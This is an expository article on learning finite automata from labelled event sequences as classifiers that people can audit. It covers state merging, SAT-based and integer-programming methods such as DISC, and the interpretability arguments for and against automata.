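# Learned finite automata as sequence classifiers that people can audit

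## Sequence classifiers, finite automata and what an audit asks

A sequence classifier is a program that assigns a label to an ordered series of events. For example, it may read the entries in a server's log and label them "intrusion" or "no intrusion", or it may classify the readings of a hospital monitor. Many of the strongest sequence classifiers are neural networks, and it is hard for a person to find out why a network chose one label over another. A finite automaton is an older and much simpler kind of classifier. It has a limited number of states, reads events one at a time, moves between states as it does so, and answers yes or no. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied how to learn automata from examples. Some now recommend learned automata for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. People can read an automaton, check it against a rule, work out why it made a decision,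 and repair it.

The argument for that recommendation includes both mathematical steps and guesses about people. We need some definitions to tell them apart.

### Symbols, traces and early answers

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, each standing for one kind of event. A trace is a finite sequence of these symbols, for instance everything that happened in one session on a company's server. *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (Shvo, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines sequence classification as predicting which label from a given set belongs to a trace. The simplest case has two labels, yes and no. When there are more, one can train a yes/no classifier for each label and combine the answers, as Shvo and colleagues do in their learning method, DISC.

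The symbols that a sequence classifier reads usually have to be made from raw data. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps and call software tools as they go. Fixed rules turn each message into a symbol. The symbol is the name of the tool if the message calls one, otherwise an action tag or a command, and if there is none of these, the sender's role and the type of content. The resulting alphabets for twelve public datasets had 6 to 42 symbols each. Two calls to the same search tool can become the same symbol even if the agent was searching for different things, and no classifier that reads only the symbols can then tell them apart.

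For many purposes, a label that arrives after the last event is too late. Shvo and colleagues mention newborns in intensive care, for whom an early diagnosis of sepsis can be life-saving. Early classification is the task of labelling a trace from its first events, and *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a survey and benchmark of the field, describes it as a search for the best time to commit to a label. In a series of length T, the classifier has only the events x₁, …, xₜ at time t, and it must choose a label no later than time T. Waiting gives it more evidence but delays the label. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) expresses this trade-off with a misclassification cost C_m(ŷ | y), for answering ŷ when the truth is y, and a delay cost C_d(t), which typically stays level or rises as t grows.

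An automaton can answer early if the data allow it. Shvo and colleagues use a simulated office in which people always take a shortest route to their destination. One of their learned automata detects people who are about to leave the building. It answers yes as soon as a person enters a certain hallway, unless that person started at the exit. This early answer is correct because, of the shortest routes from either of the two offices, only those to the exit pass through that hallway.

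### The automaton and its language

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five parts, written M = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states, Σ is the alphabet, q₀ is the start state, and F is the subset of Q containing the accepting states. The transition function δ takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state. "Deterministic" means that the current state and symbol allow only one next state. To classify a trace a₁a₂…aₙ, the automaton starts in state r₀ = q₀ and applies δ once per symbol, so that rᵢ = δ(rᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). It accepts the trace if the last state rₙ is in F and rejects it otherwise. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) allows δ to be undefined for some pairs of state and symbol, and the automaton rejects any trace that needs a missing transition. Such an automaton can be made complete by adding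 one dead-end state.

For example, a classifier might monitor server sessions for signs of a break-in. Its alphabet has three symbols: f for a failed login, s for a successful login and x for a data export. The classifier has four states, and only q3 is accepting.

| State | after f | after s | after x |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | q1 | q0 | q0 |
| q1 | q2 | q0 | q0 |
| q2 | q2 | q2 | q3 |
| q3 (accepting) | q3 | q3 | q3 |

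On the trace ffsx, this login automaton passes through q0, q1, q2, q2 and q3, and accepts. On fsfx, it passes through q0, q1, q0, q1 and q0, and rejects. The two traces contain the same events in a different order, so a classifier that only counted events could not separate them.

The language of an automaton is the set of all traces that it accepts. For the login automaton, this is every trace with two failed logins in a row and an export later. The set is infinite, but the four rows of the table describe it completely. Of the 81 traces of length four, for example, the automaton accepts seven: ffsx, fffx, sffx, xffx and the three that begin with ffx. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the traces in it.

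The table also shows how early the automaton can classify a session. No arrow leads out of q3, so a yes is final as soon as the export happens, and a security team can act on it while the session is still running. A no can always become a yes if the session continues, because q3 can be reached from each of the other three states.

### What a state stands for

Each state of the login automaton records something about the session so far. In q0, there have been no two consecutive failures, and the last event, if there was one, was not a failure. In q1, there have been no two consecutive failures, but the last event was a failure. In q2, two consecutive failures have occurred and no export has followed them. In q3, an export has followed them. The automaton keeps no other information about the session. For example, ff, sxsff and ffsssf all lead to q2, so the automaton processes whatever comes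 next in the same way.

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 turns this into a general account of what a state is. Two histories are equivalent if, whatever events follow, either both of the extended traces belong to the language or neither does. According to the theorem, a language is regular exactly when its histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest DFA for the language has one state for each class, so each state represents a set of equivalent histories.

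By this test, the login automaton is already as small as possible. The continuation x separates q2 from q0 and q1, and the empty continuation separates q3 from all the other states. Separating q0 from q1 takes two events, because no single event leads from either state to acceptance. The continuation fx leads from q1 to q3, but from q0 back to q0. The theorem also shows that no finite automaton can recognize certain sets of traces, such as those with equally many failed and successful logins. The histories f, ff, fff and so on each need a different number of successes to restore the balance, so each needs its own state, and no finite number of states is enough. Shvo and colleagues accordingly list counting and unbounded memory among the limits of their method.

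Recurrent networks and transformers also condense a history, but into a list of real numbers rather than an entry in a short table. Butoi and colleagues trained both kinds of network to answer yes or no about a string. In both, the network turns the string into a series of vectors h₀, h₁, …, hₙ. A final layer multiplies the last vector by learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. The network accepts if the probability is at least one half. A recurrent network (including the LSTM, which has gates that regulate what it keeps) computes each vector from the previous vector and the current symbol, a step that *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares to the transition function of an automaton. A transformer computes the vector at each position by attention, a weighted mixing of information from that position and the earlier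 ones, and repeats this over several layers without passing a single state along.

Automata and transformers differ partly in form. In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) define both as state encoders, which are functions from a trace to a series of states where the i-th state depends only on the first i symbols. They show that an idealised transformer, in which every attention step picks out exactly one earlier position, is equivalent to a "counter-free" automaton, one in which repeating any block of symbols eventually stops changing the state. The login automaton is counter-free, so a transformer could in principle make exactly the same decisions, but an auditor would not have the automaton's table to read.

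A trained network may also treat two histories differently when they have the same future. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map is itself an automaton, with 4,580 intersections as its states and compass directions as its symbols. The transformers' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time. But two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and the transformers were far from consistent in this. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist, and route-finding broke down once they introduced detours. Checking only the next turn can miss these failures, for the same reason that no single event separates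 q0 from q1. These networks generated routes and did not classify them, so the finding applies to classifiers only by analogy, but it is still a reason for caution about inferring an orderly set of states from good predictions on ordinary data.

### The four tasks of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic and independent evaluation based on evidence, typically against standards fixed beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records and claims as well as its technology. Only part of such an audit concerns the classifier itself. In that part, the auditor has to establish what the classifier does, compare that with what it should do, and say what to correct. For a classifier of traces, this involves four tasks, which are easiest to see on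 the login automaton.

The most basic audit task is to predict a decision by hand. Given the table and the trace ffsx, a person can find the automaton's answer with four look-ups. Someone who can do this for any trace knows how to operate the classifier but may not yet understand what it is for.

Verifying a rule means showing that it holds for every possible trace, including unrecorded ones. For example, the automaton never accepts a session without an export, because the only arrow into q3 from another state is labelled x. The rule that a successful login cancels earlier failures does not hold, and ffsx is a witness, a concrete trace that violates the rule. Auditors can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and have a program check them.

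Explaining a decision means identifying the events that made a difference to it. In ffsx, the third event made no difference, because the automaton would also have accepted the sequence with f or x in its place. The run through the states does not show this directly, since it lists every step alike. For that reason, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, hold that tracing the path does not necessarily explain the outcome.

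An auditor may also want to correct the automaton. Suppose the company does want a successful login to cancel earlier failures, and somebody redirects the arrow for s in q2 back to q0. The automaton now rejects ffsx and accepts exactly the traces that contain ffx. Shvo and colleagues instead make corrections by building the product of the old classifier and a second automaton for the new requirement. The product runs the two side by side and accepts only the traces that both accept. They warn that such a change can reject traces labelled positive in the training data, so whoever makes it should test the result on the data again.

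The company still has to decide whether it should want this correction. An employee who mistypes a password twice, gets in at the third attempt and exports a report leaves the trace ffsx, and so does an intruder who guesses the password at the third attempt and exports a report. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a model against a stated rule, from validation, which judges whether the model or the rule is what people want. The automaton can supply the witness that prompts a discussion about validation, but no calculation on its four states can distinguish the employee from the intruder.

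### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Verma and colleagues object that people confuse auditability with transparency and explainability. In their terms, a system is transparent if information about it is available, and explainable if people can understand how it works. It is auditable if it can be evaluated systematically and independently, whether or not it is transparent. A bank can audit an opaque fraud detector to some extent by feeding it test cases and inspecting the records of how its makers built it. Transparency still makes an audit easier, and the case for automata rests on it, so it matters which kind of transparency automata have.

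Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and asked that anyone making this claim specify a definition. Lipton mainly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and step through its calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every part has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure, for example whether one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Researchers still sort models by these levels, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

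The login automaton is simulatable and decomposable, but it has only four states and a person designed it. Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same reasoning applies to automata, though they are not on his list. Cho and colleagues ran RPNI, an older learning algorithm, on the records of a coding agent, and its automaton had 59,510 states when the run hit a 120-second time limit. The result was still a DFA, but it was too large for anyone to read. Their own construction gave between 7 and 43 states on each of the twelve datasets. Lipton notes that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction, since these can grow at different rates. In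 an automaton, a trace of ten events takes ten look-ups whether there are four states or sixty thousand, so a person can still predict by hand when the whole machine is far too large to hold in mind.

Decomposability is also less certain than it looks. A learning algorithm returns only numbered states and arrows, so somebody has to supply the interpretation that q2 means "two failures in a row and no export since". The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that each state of a smallest automaton is a class of histories with a common future, but not that the class has a short description in English. Being small also doesn't make an automaton informative. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) argues that a smaller DFA is better for explanation, but also points out that a one-state automaton that accepts every trace fits any set of positive examples and gives the reader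 no information.

People usually explain neural networks post hoc, with a generated sentence, a map of the inputs that most influenced the output, or a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the imitation because nobody would need the original if the simple model matched it everywhere. If the two disagree on, for example, 10% of cases, the imitation is wrong about those cases, and a person relying on one of its explanations cannot know whether that explanation is wrong. Even when an imitation reproduces the outputs well, it may use different information from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that depended on race and concluded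 that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores fairly well using race even if COMPAS never used it.

Researchers sometimes build an automaton as a surrogate, a readable model that imitates a neural network while the network still makes the decisions. Rudin's objection applies in full to this use. In other cases, they learn the automaton from labelled traces and use it to make the decisions. Reading the automaton is the same as reading the classifier only in the second case.

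Why people should find automata in particular readable is the subject of Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, who name four properties:

- An automaton has a graphical representation, a diagram of states with labelled arrows.
- Its computation is transparent, because each step has the same form and a person can follow it by eye.
- It is generative, so that one can produce sample traces from it, or query it with a model checker, a program that tests formal properties.
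- Its theory is well studied, and engineers already use state machines to design systems.

The diagram and the step-by-step computation help people make predictions by hand. Verification and correction rely on the theory, particularly the fact that products and complements of automata are also automata. None of the four measures how well people read an automaton, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They write that interpretability depends on what the user needs the model for and is not inherent in the model. They also think automata are most useful in unsupervised learning, where a researcher explores data without labels or a clear target to optimise. A classifier has both, and an auditor who signs one off cannot accept the occasional misreading that an expert browsing a diagram for ideas can.

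### The argument in five premises

The case for learned automata as classifiers that people can audit then runs as follows.

1. The automaton is the whole classifier. It makes the decisions, and nothing else takes part in them.
2. Questions about the automaton have exact answers that are cheap to compute.
3. People can read the automaton and notice errors in it.
4. The loss of accuracy, compared with the best available model, is tolerable.
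5. Neural sequence models lack these advantages.

If all five premises hold, people who need to audit a sequence classifier have good reason to use a learned automaton instead of a neural network. But the premises are of different kinds, and some could hold even if others fail.

In practice, the automaton is often only part of the classifier. Some procedure first turns raw records into symbols for it to read. DISC trains one automaton per label and then combines their answers using probabilities estimated from separate data, so the final label comes from the combination. In the work of Cho and colleagues, every state is accepting, and the prediction that an agent will fail comes from statistics computed over the states. An exact result about the automaton is still correct in all these cases, but it is not a result about the decision that reaches the user.

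The answers are provably exact for every DFA, good or bad. Given a rule, a program can check an automaton with thousands of states, too many for a person to survey. People have to read the automaton to find errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as the arrow that keeps ffs in q2. If the premise about readers turned out to be false, an audit could check only the rules that somebody had written in advance, which would be less than the advocates promise but still quite useful.

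Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. She cites work on failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements. A well-chosen alphabet gives an automaton meaningful features, but Rudin's examples are mostly tables of attributes, in which order plays no part. A model that must represent every history with a few states may lose more accuracy. Shvo and colleagues report accuracy near that of an LSTM on most of their datasets and claim no advantage over it. How much loss of accuracy is tolerable depends on how serious a mistake would be.

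The premise about neural networks is the most likely to change with time, because it compares automata with the methods available for analysing networks. Better methods would weaken the reason to prefer automata, though automata would remain just as auditable. The premise about readers has to be tested in experiments with people, which the early advocates did not supply. Shvo and colleagues wrote that the value of each service depends on the user, the domain and the task, and left detailed study of that value to a separate paper.

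## How an automaton is learned from labelled sequences

Someone who knows what a break-in looks like can write the login automaton by hand. For most classification problems, nobody knows the automaton in advance, so an algorithm has to construct it from traces that people have labelled. Many different automata usually fit the same traces, so the choice of algorithm determines which one people read and how large it is. Most methods start with a prefix tree and then shrink it.

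### The prefix tree and state merging

In a prefix tree, every training trace is a path from the root, and traces that begin with the same symbols share the start of their paths. For example, a sample over the symbols a and b might contain two positive traces, b and aa, and one negative trace, ab. Its tree has five nodes, one for the empty trace (the root) and one each for a, b, aa and ab. Nodes b and aa are labelled "accept" and ab is labelled "reject". The root and node a have no label because no training trace ends there.

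The tree classifies every trace in the sample correctly but can't classify new ones. It has no path for the trace ba, for example. Covering new traces requires joining nodes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two nodes belong together if their histories have the same future. But the sample shows only a small part of each node's future, so any choice of nodes to join is a guess. State merging joins two nodes if the sample contains no evidence against it.

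One merge can force others, as *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) explains. If both merged nodes have a child under b, the new node would have two arrows for b, which a deterministic automaton cannot have. The algorithm therefore merges the two children as well, then any of their children that clash, and so on down the tree. The whole merge fails if it would combine an accepting node with a rejecting one.

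The classic merging algorithm is RPNI, short for "regular positive and negative inference", which Oncina and García published in 1992. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes it with colours. Red nodes are the states found so far, and blue nodes are their children, which are next in line. At the start, only the root is red. RPNI takes a blue node and tries to merge it with a red one. If no red node will do, the blue node turns red and becomes a new state. The algorithm stops when there are no blue nodes left. On the sample, with shorter nodes first and then alphabetical order, it goes like this:

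| Blue node | Merge with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a | root | Fails, because b (accept) would fall together with ab (reject). The node a turns red. |
| b | root | Works. The root now accepts, and b leads from the root back to itself. |
| aa | root | Works. The symbol a now leads from state a back to the root. |
| ab | root | Fails, because the root accepts. |
| ab | a | Works. State a now rejects, and b leads from it back to itself. |

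The failure in the top row comes from a forced merge. Joining the root and node a also requires joining their children under b, which are the nodes b and ab, and these have opposite labels. The root and a have no labels of their own, so they don't conflict directly.

The result has two states. The symbol a switches between them, b leaves the state unchanged, and only the start state accepts, so the automaton accepts exactly the traces with an even number of a's. That includes the empty trace and bbbb, which nobody labelled. No smaller automaton fits the sample, because a one-state automaton accepts either every trace or none, but this is not the only two-state automaton that fits.

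RPNI is guaranteed to learn the target language if its training traces are correctly labelled and include a characteristic sample. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, define a characteristic sample for a language as a set of labelled traces from which the algorithm learns exactly that language, even after any number of correctly labelled traces are added. For RPNI, every regular language has such a sample, with size polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton for the language. The three traces above are a characteristic sample for "an even number of a's" if RPNI processes the nodes in the order of the table. More data cannot remove the clash between b and ab, and the successful merges joined histories that have the same future in this language, so no correct label can contradict them. With a real dataset, however, one can't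 check whether it contains a characteristic sample without already knowing the automaton, and a single wrong label voids the guarantee.

Without a characteristic sample, RPNI still returns an automaton that fits the data, but it may be much larger than the smallest one that does. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) notes that RPNI often produces small automata in practice, but Cho and colleagues were left with 59,510 states after two minutes on a coding agent's records.

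The order of merges matters a lot because RPNI never undoes one. In the pseudocode given by Hammerschmidt and colleagues, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) scores every possible merge of a red node with a blue node and carries out the one with the highest score. The score is usually the number of accepting nodes merged with accepting nodes plus the number of rejecting nodes merged with rejecting nodes. This hardly helps on the three-trace sample. Once a is red, all six possible merges score zero, and no merge scores a point (aa with the root) until b has been merged with the root. In a large sample, many traces pass through the nodes near the root, and *FlexFringe* (2022), which describes a current state-merging tool, gives this as the reason the early algorithms began there.

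EDSM won the 1997 Abbadingo competition for learning automata, tied with a method that relied on much heavier search. EDSM does badly when the alphabet is large and the data are sparse. The later StaMinA competition used random automata with about 50 states. On its hardest problems, with 50 symbols and an eighth of the training data, EDSM labelled 52% of the test traces correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

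### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

Researchers usually look for the smallest automaton that fits the sample, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the most likely one. A smaller automaton also takes an auditor less time to read. But Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given sample. Anyone can check a proposed automaton quickly by running the traces through it, but a fast method for finding one would also yield fast methods for many other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Gold's proof was about Mealy machines, which produce an output symbol at every step and have no accepting states. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2024) gives a new proof for DFAs with two symbols.

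Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) cite a result by Pitt and Warmuth that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding even a nearly smallest automaton, unless P = NP. Trying every possible table is infeasible even for small automata. With ten states and twenty symbols, the table has 200 entries with ten options each, which makes 10²⁰⁰ possible tables.

These results concern the worst case, and practical instances may be much easier. SAT solvers are programs that take a formula with true-or-false variables and either find values that make it true or prove that there are none. They have become very good at this. Heule and Verwer translated the search for a small automaton into such a formula, first in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata* and then in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers* (2010).

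Their translation treats the states as colours and tests whether k colours are enough for the nodes of the prefix tree. One set of variables records each node's colour, another records which colours accept, and a third records the arrows, which show where each symbol leads from each colour. The formula requires that every node has a colour, that no accepting node shares its colour with a rejecting node, and that each node's colour is reached by an arrow from its parent's colour. It also forbids two arrows from one colour under the same symbol. The arrow variables let the number of clauses grow in proportion to the number of tree nodes rather than to its square.

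If the solver finds a colouring, that colouring gives the automaton. If it proves that none exists, k states are too few, and the procedure tries again with k + 1. The first automaton found therefore has the fewest possible states. Heule and Verwer shorten this search by looking for a group of nodes that must all have different colours. In the three-trace sample, b and ab are such a pair, so the search can start with two colours, and the solver succeeds with those. Fixing the colours of these nodes also prevents the solver from trying the same colouring again under every renaming of the colours.

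Heule and Verwer tested this on a collection of 810 benchmark problems, concentrating on the larger ones, with 16 to 21 states. Their SAT encodings and two search procedures built on state merging each solved every problem within about five minutes. The search procedures were faster on average, but the better SAT encoding was faster on the hardest problems.

The StaMinA competition's problems were too large for the solver alone. In *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, Heule and Verwer therefore started with EDSM merges, where the evidence is strongest, and gave the remaining problem to the solver once it was small enough. Together with a new score for merges, this won the competition and raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 52% to 95%. But part of the gain came from running a randomised version many times and combining the resulting automata by vote, so anyone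 auditing the classifier has to read many automata and the voting rule.

### How DISC chooses an automaton

RPNI, EDSM and the SAT encoding all require the automaton to fit every label. DISC, the method of Shvo and colleagues, allows misclassified sequences and searches for the best compromise between errors and complexity. It formulates the search as a mixed integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities and some of the variables must be whole numbers. The solver finds the optimum if it has enough time.

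DISC also begins with a prefix tree and assigns a state to each node. The variable x(n, q) is 1 if node n gets state q and 0 otherwise. Similarly, d(q, σ, q′) is 1 if the symbol σ leads from state q to state q′. The main constraints are these:

- Every node gets exactly one state, so the sum of x(n, q) over all q is 1.
- The root gets the start state.
- Every state has exactly one arrow for each symbol, so the sum of d(q, σ, q′) over all q′ is 1.
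- Certain states are absorbing, which means that all their arrows lead back to themselves.
- The assignment follows the arrows: x(p, q) + x(n, q′) − 1 ≤ d(q, σ, q′), where p is the parent of n and σ the symbol between them.

The inequality in the last item enforces the same condition as the arrow clauses in the SAT formula. If the parent has state q and the child has state q′, the left side is 1 and the arrow must exist. In all other cases the left side is 0 or −1, so the inequality holds whether or not the arrow exists.

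To measure errors, DISC counts how many positive and how many negative training traces pass through or end at each node. In the three-trace sample, two positive traces and one negative trace start at the root, one positive and one negative trace pass through node a, and every other node has one trace. A node in an accepting state adds its number of negative traces to the error, and a node in a rejecting state adds its number of positive traces. Nodes in the middle of a trace count too, so automata that classify traces correctly early have a lower error. The lowest possible error on this sample is 2, one for the root and one for a, and the even-a automaton achieves it. In practice, DISC divides each trace's contribution by its length so that long traces do not dominate, and it can weight the two kinds of error differently if one label is much rarer than the other.

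The solver then minimises

total error + λₑ · (arrows between different states) + λₜ · (tree nodes outside the absorbing states).

There are two absorbing states, one accepting and one rejecting. Once a trace reaches either, its classification is final, as when a session reaches q3 in the login automaton. The last term favours automata that leave fewer nodes outside the absorbing states, and it can change which automaton the solver returns. For example, an automaton that rejects after the first a and accepts for good after the second has the same error on the sample as the even-a automaton, 2, and the same number of arrows between different states, also 2. But it leaves only four nodes outside the absorbing states, whereas the even-a automaton leaves all five, so DISC would choose it even though nothing in the three labels favours it.

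Shvo and colleagues gave the solver, a commercial program called Gurobi, 15 minutes to find each automaton. A run that reaches this limit can return only the best automaton found so far, without a proof that it is the best possible. They allowed at most 5 states on two of the datasets, a computer game and a set of household sensor recordings, and at most 10 on the others. They set the weight for absorbing states to 0.001 throughout. For the weight on arrows, they tried eleven values between 0.0001 and 10 and kept the automaton that did best on a held-out fifth of the training traces. The household dataset was too small for this, so they tried only three values on it and compared results on the training traces themselves.

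### What the penalties do about noise

Real labels contain mistakes, and the events may be noisy. If the same trace occurs twice with different labels, no automaton fits the sample. If a wrong label doesn't contradict another label, an exact method has to fit it. For example, if somebody marks one session with the trace ffx as harmless by mistake, the algorithm must find something that distinguishes this session from the real break-ins and add states to track it. These states make the automaton bigger and cause it to misclassify new sessions that resemble the mislabelled one.

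A cap on the number of states limits this, as does the penalty on arrows. In DISC, a trace of n events contributes 1/n to each of the n + 1 nodes on its path, or a little over 1 in total. If the weight on arrows is 3, an extra arrow is worth adding only if it removes about as much error as three completely misjudged traces (ignoring the weights for rare labels). A pattern that occurs in many traces can therefore justify an extra arrow, but one bad label can't. Shvo and colleagues tried no value below 3 on the household recordings, which are particularly noisy.

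The absorbing states also help because once the automaton enters one, a stray event later in the trace can't overturn its decision. The drawback is that a later event that matters can't change the decision either.

Shvo and colleagues call the two penalties crucial for learning automata that generalise, and report that their automata were much smaller than those of an exact-fitting baseline and did better on most of the datasets. However, that baseline was rather weak. It collapsed only the branches of the tree whose traces all had the same label, and gave every other node its own state. RPNI or a SAT solver would have merged many of these nodes. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using a barely compressed tree on noisy data, but weaker evidence against the established learning algorithms.

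Exact methods can also tolerate some noise. *BFS-based SBPs for DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2015) extends the SAT approach to allow up to k wrong labels. Shvo and colleagues object that k is not a natural quantity to choose, which seems fair, since people rarely know how many of their labels are wrong. The weight on arrows is no more natural, but one can at least tune it on held-out traces.

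### From several automata to one label

Each of DISC's automata separates the traces of one class from all others, and their answers can conflict. Several automata may accept the same trace, or none. DISC therefore treats each answer as a piece of evidence and computes a probability for every class. Let D(c) be the answer, accept or reject, of the automaton for class c. Then the probability that c is the true class is proportional to

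p(c) · p(D(c) | c is the true class) / p(D(c) | c is not the true class).

The formula above follows from Bayes' rule and two assumptions. The first is that the automata err independently given the true class. The second is that the probability of each automaton's answer depends only on whether the trace belongs to that automaton's own class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of c given the answers is proportional to p(c) times the probability of all the answers given c. Under the first assumption, the probability of all the answers is a product with one factor per automaton. Under the second, every automaton except the one for c contributes the probability of its answer to a trace from another class. Dividing by the product of these "other class" probabilities over all the automata, which is the same for every c, gives the formula.

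For example, suppose three classes are equally common and each class's automaton accepts 80% of the traces from that class and 10% of all other traces. If only the automaton for class A accepts, A scores 0.8/0.1 = 8 and the other classes score 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 each, so A has a probability of about 95%. If the automata for A and B both accept, each of those two classes has a probability of about 49%. If all three reject, each class has a probability of one third.

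Shvo and colleagues estimate these rates on traces held back from training. The independence assumption is doubtful, because all the automata are learned from the same tree, and an unusual trace could easily cause errors in several at once. The rates also stay the same whatever the length of the trace, although an automaton is presumably less reliable after two events than after two hundred. Shvo and colleagues considered making the rates depend on length, but that would have meant estimating many more numbers from little data. To reproduce a label by hand, an auditor needs the automata, these rates and the frequency of each class.

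### Training an automaton like a neural network

Solvers slow down as automata grow, and exact solvers fail when labels are wrong. Neural networks can handle both problems because they learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce the error slightly. Gradient descent does not work directly on an automaton, because an arrow either leads to a state or doesn't and so cannot be adjusted slightly. Umili and Capobianco's *DeepDFA* therefore trains a probabilistic automaton and gradually makes it deterministic.

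In a probabilistic automaton, each symbol has a certain probability of leading from one state to another. The matrix T[a] holds these probabilities for symbol a, and each of its rows sums to 1. The classifier keeps a vector h of the probabilities of being in each state. This vector starts at (1, 0, …, 0), and each event xₜ updates it to hₜ = hₜ₋₁T[xₜ]. After the last event, the probability of acceptance is the dot product of h and a vector of each state's acceptance probability. Every step is differentiable, so one can train the automaton on labelled traces in the same way as a recurrent network.

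DeepDFA computes the probabilities from adjustable scores, which it first divides by a number called the temperature. If two possible next states have scores 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the state with the higher score gets more than 99.99%. Training starts at temperature 1 and lowers it after every pass through the data, until each row has practically all its weight on one state. The result is an ordinary DFA, and Umili and Capobianco then use a standard algorithm to remove superfluous states. Starting at a low temperature can prevent the system from learning properly, although it would be simpler. Rounding the probabilities only at the end might produce an automaton that behaves differently from the trained model.

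The trained network becomes the automaton, so the automaton is not a surrogate in Rudin's sense and has no separate model to misrepresent. Umili and Capobianco report better results than an exact SAT method when the automaton behind the data had more than 20 states or some of the labels were wrong, and competitive results otherwise. The random automata in these tests had 10 to 30 states but only two or three symbols, compared with 6 to 42 symbols in the agent records of Cho and colleagues. There is also no proof that the learned automaton is the smallest possible, or even that it fits the sample.

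In *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning*, Hosseinkhani and Leucker (2025) use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. For each state and symbol, their program tries different next states and records in a table how well each one works. They report that it often outperformed RPNI on their benchmarks.

### Traces without negative labels, or without any

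Every sample so far has contained both positive and negative traces, but negative ones can be hard to get. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* gives the example of self-driving cars, where collecting examples of undesirable behaviour would be unrealistic. With positive traces alone, two useless automata always fit the sample, one that accepts everything and one that accepts exactly the sample. Limiting the automaton to n states rules out the second if n is small enough. Requiring its language to be as small as possible rules out the first. This means that no other automaton with at most n states accepts the whole sample and only part of that language.

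The best existing algorithm starts with the automaton that accepts everything and repeatedly uses a SAT solver to find one with a strictly smaller language. Nobody has ruled out that this takes exponentially many steps. In their word-counting paper, Bordais and Neider instead minimise the number of accepted traces of length at most 2n − 2, where n is the maximum number of states. This length is sufficient because any two such automata with different languages disagree on at least one trace within it. The problem is still NP-complete, but binary search can find the minimum, using about 78 solver calls for ten states and twenty symbols. In their experiments, the new algorithm was slower than the old one, and they recommend counting mainly as a way to give the old algorithm a better starting point.

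An automaton learned this way rejects a trace because accepting it was unnecessary to cover the positive examples with n states, not because a label marked the trace as negative.

In *Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization*, Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues (2023) learn an automaton from unlabelled traces. The user supplies only a rough range for the share of traces that are anomalies, such as 10% to 20%, and the program looks for the smallest automaton that accepts a share within that range. They hope that a simple automaton can separate anomalies from normal traces more easily than it can pick out an arbitrary mixture of the two. They prove that this problem is NP-complete too, and solve it with a mixed integer program much like DISC's. In another version, the user fixes the number of states and a lower limit on how many traces the automaton accepts, and the program looks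 for the automaton that accepts the fewest traces within that limit.

They tested the method on plans for household tasks, with nine plans for one task to every plan for some other task. For all seven tasks, the program found a two-state automaton in less than 0.2 seconds. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported anomalies that are real with the share of real anomalies that are reported, was a perfect 1.00 for three tasks but only 0.46 for the worst. These runs set the limits on the share of anomalies by rounding the true share down and up to the nearest percent, but a user without labels would not know the true share. Looser limits changed the scores and improved them for one task.

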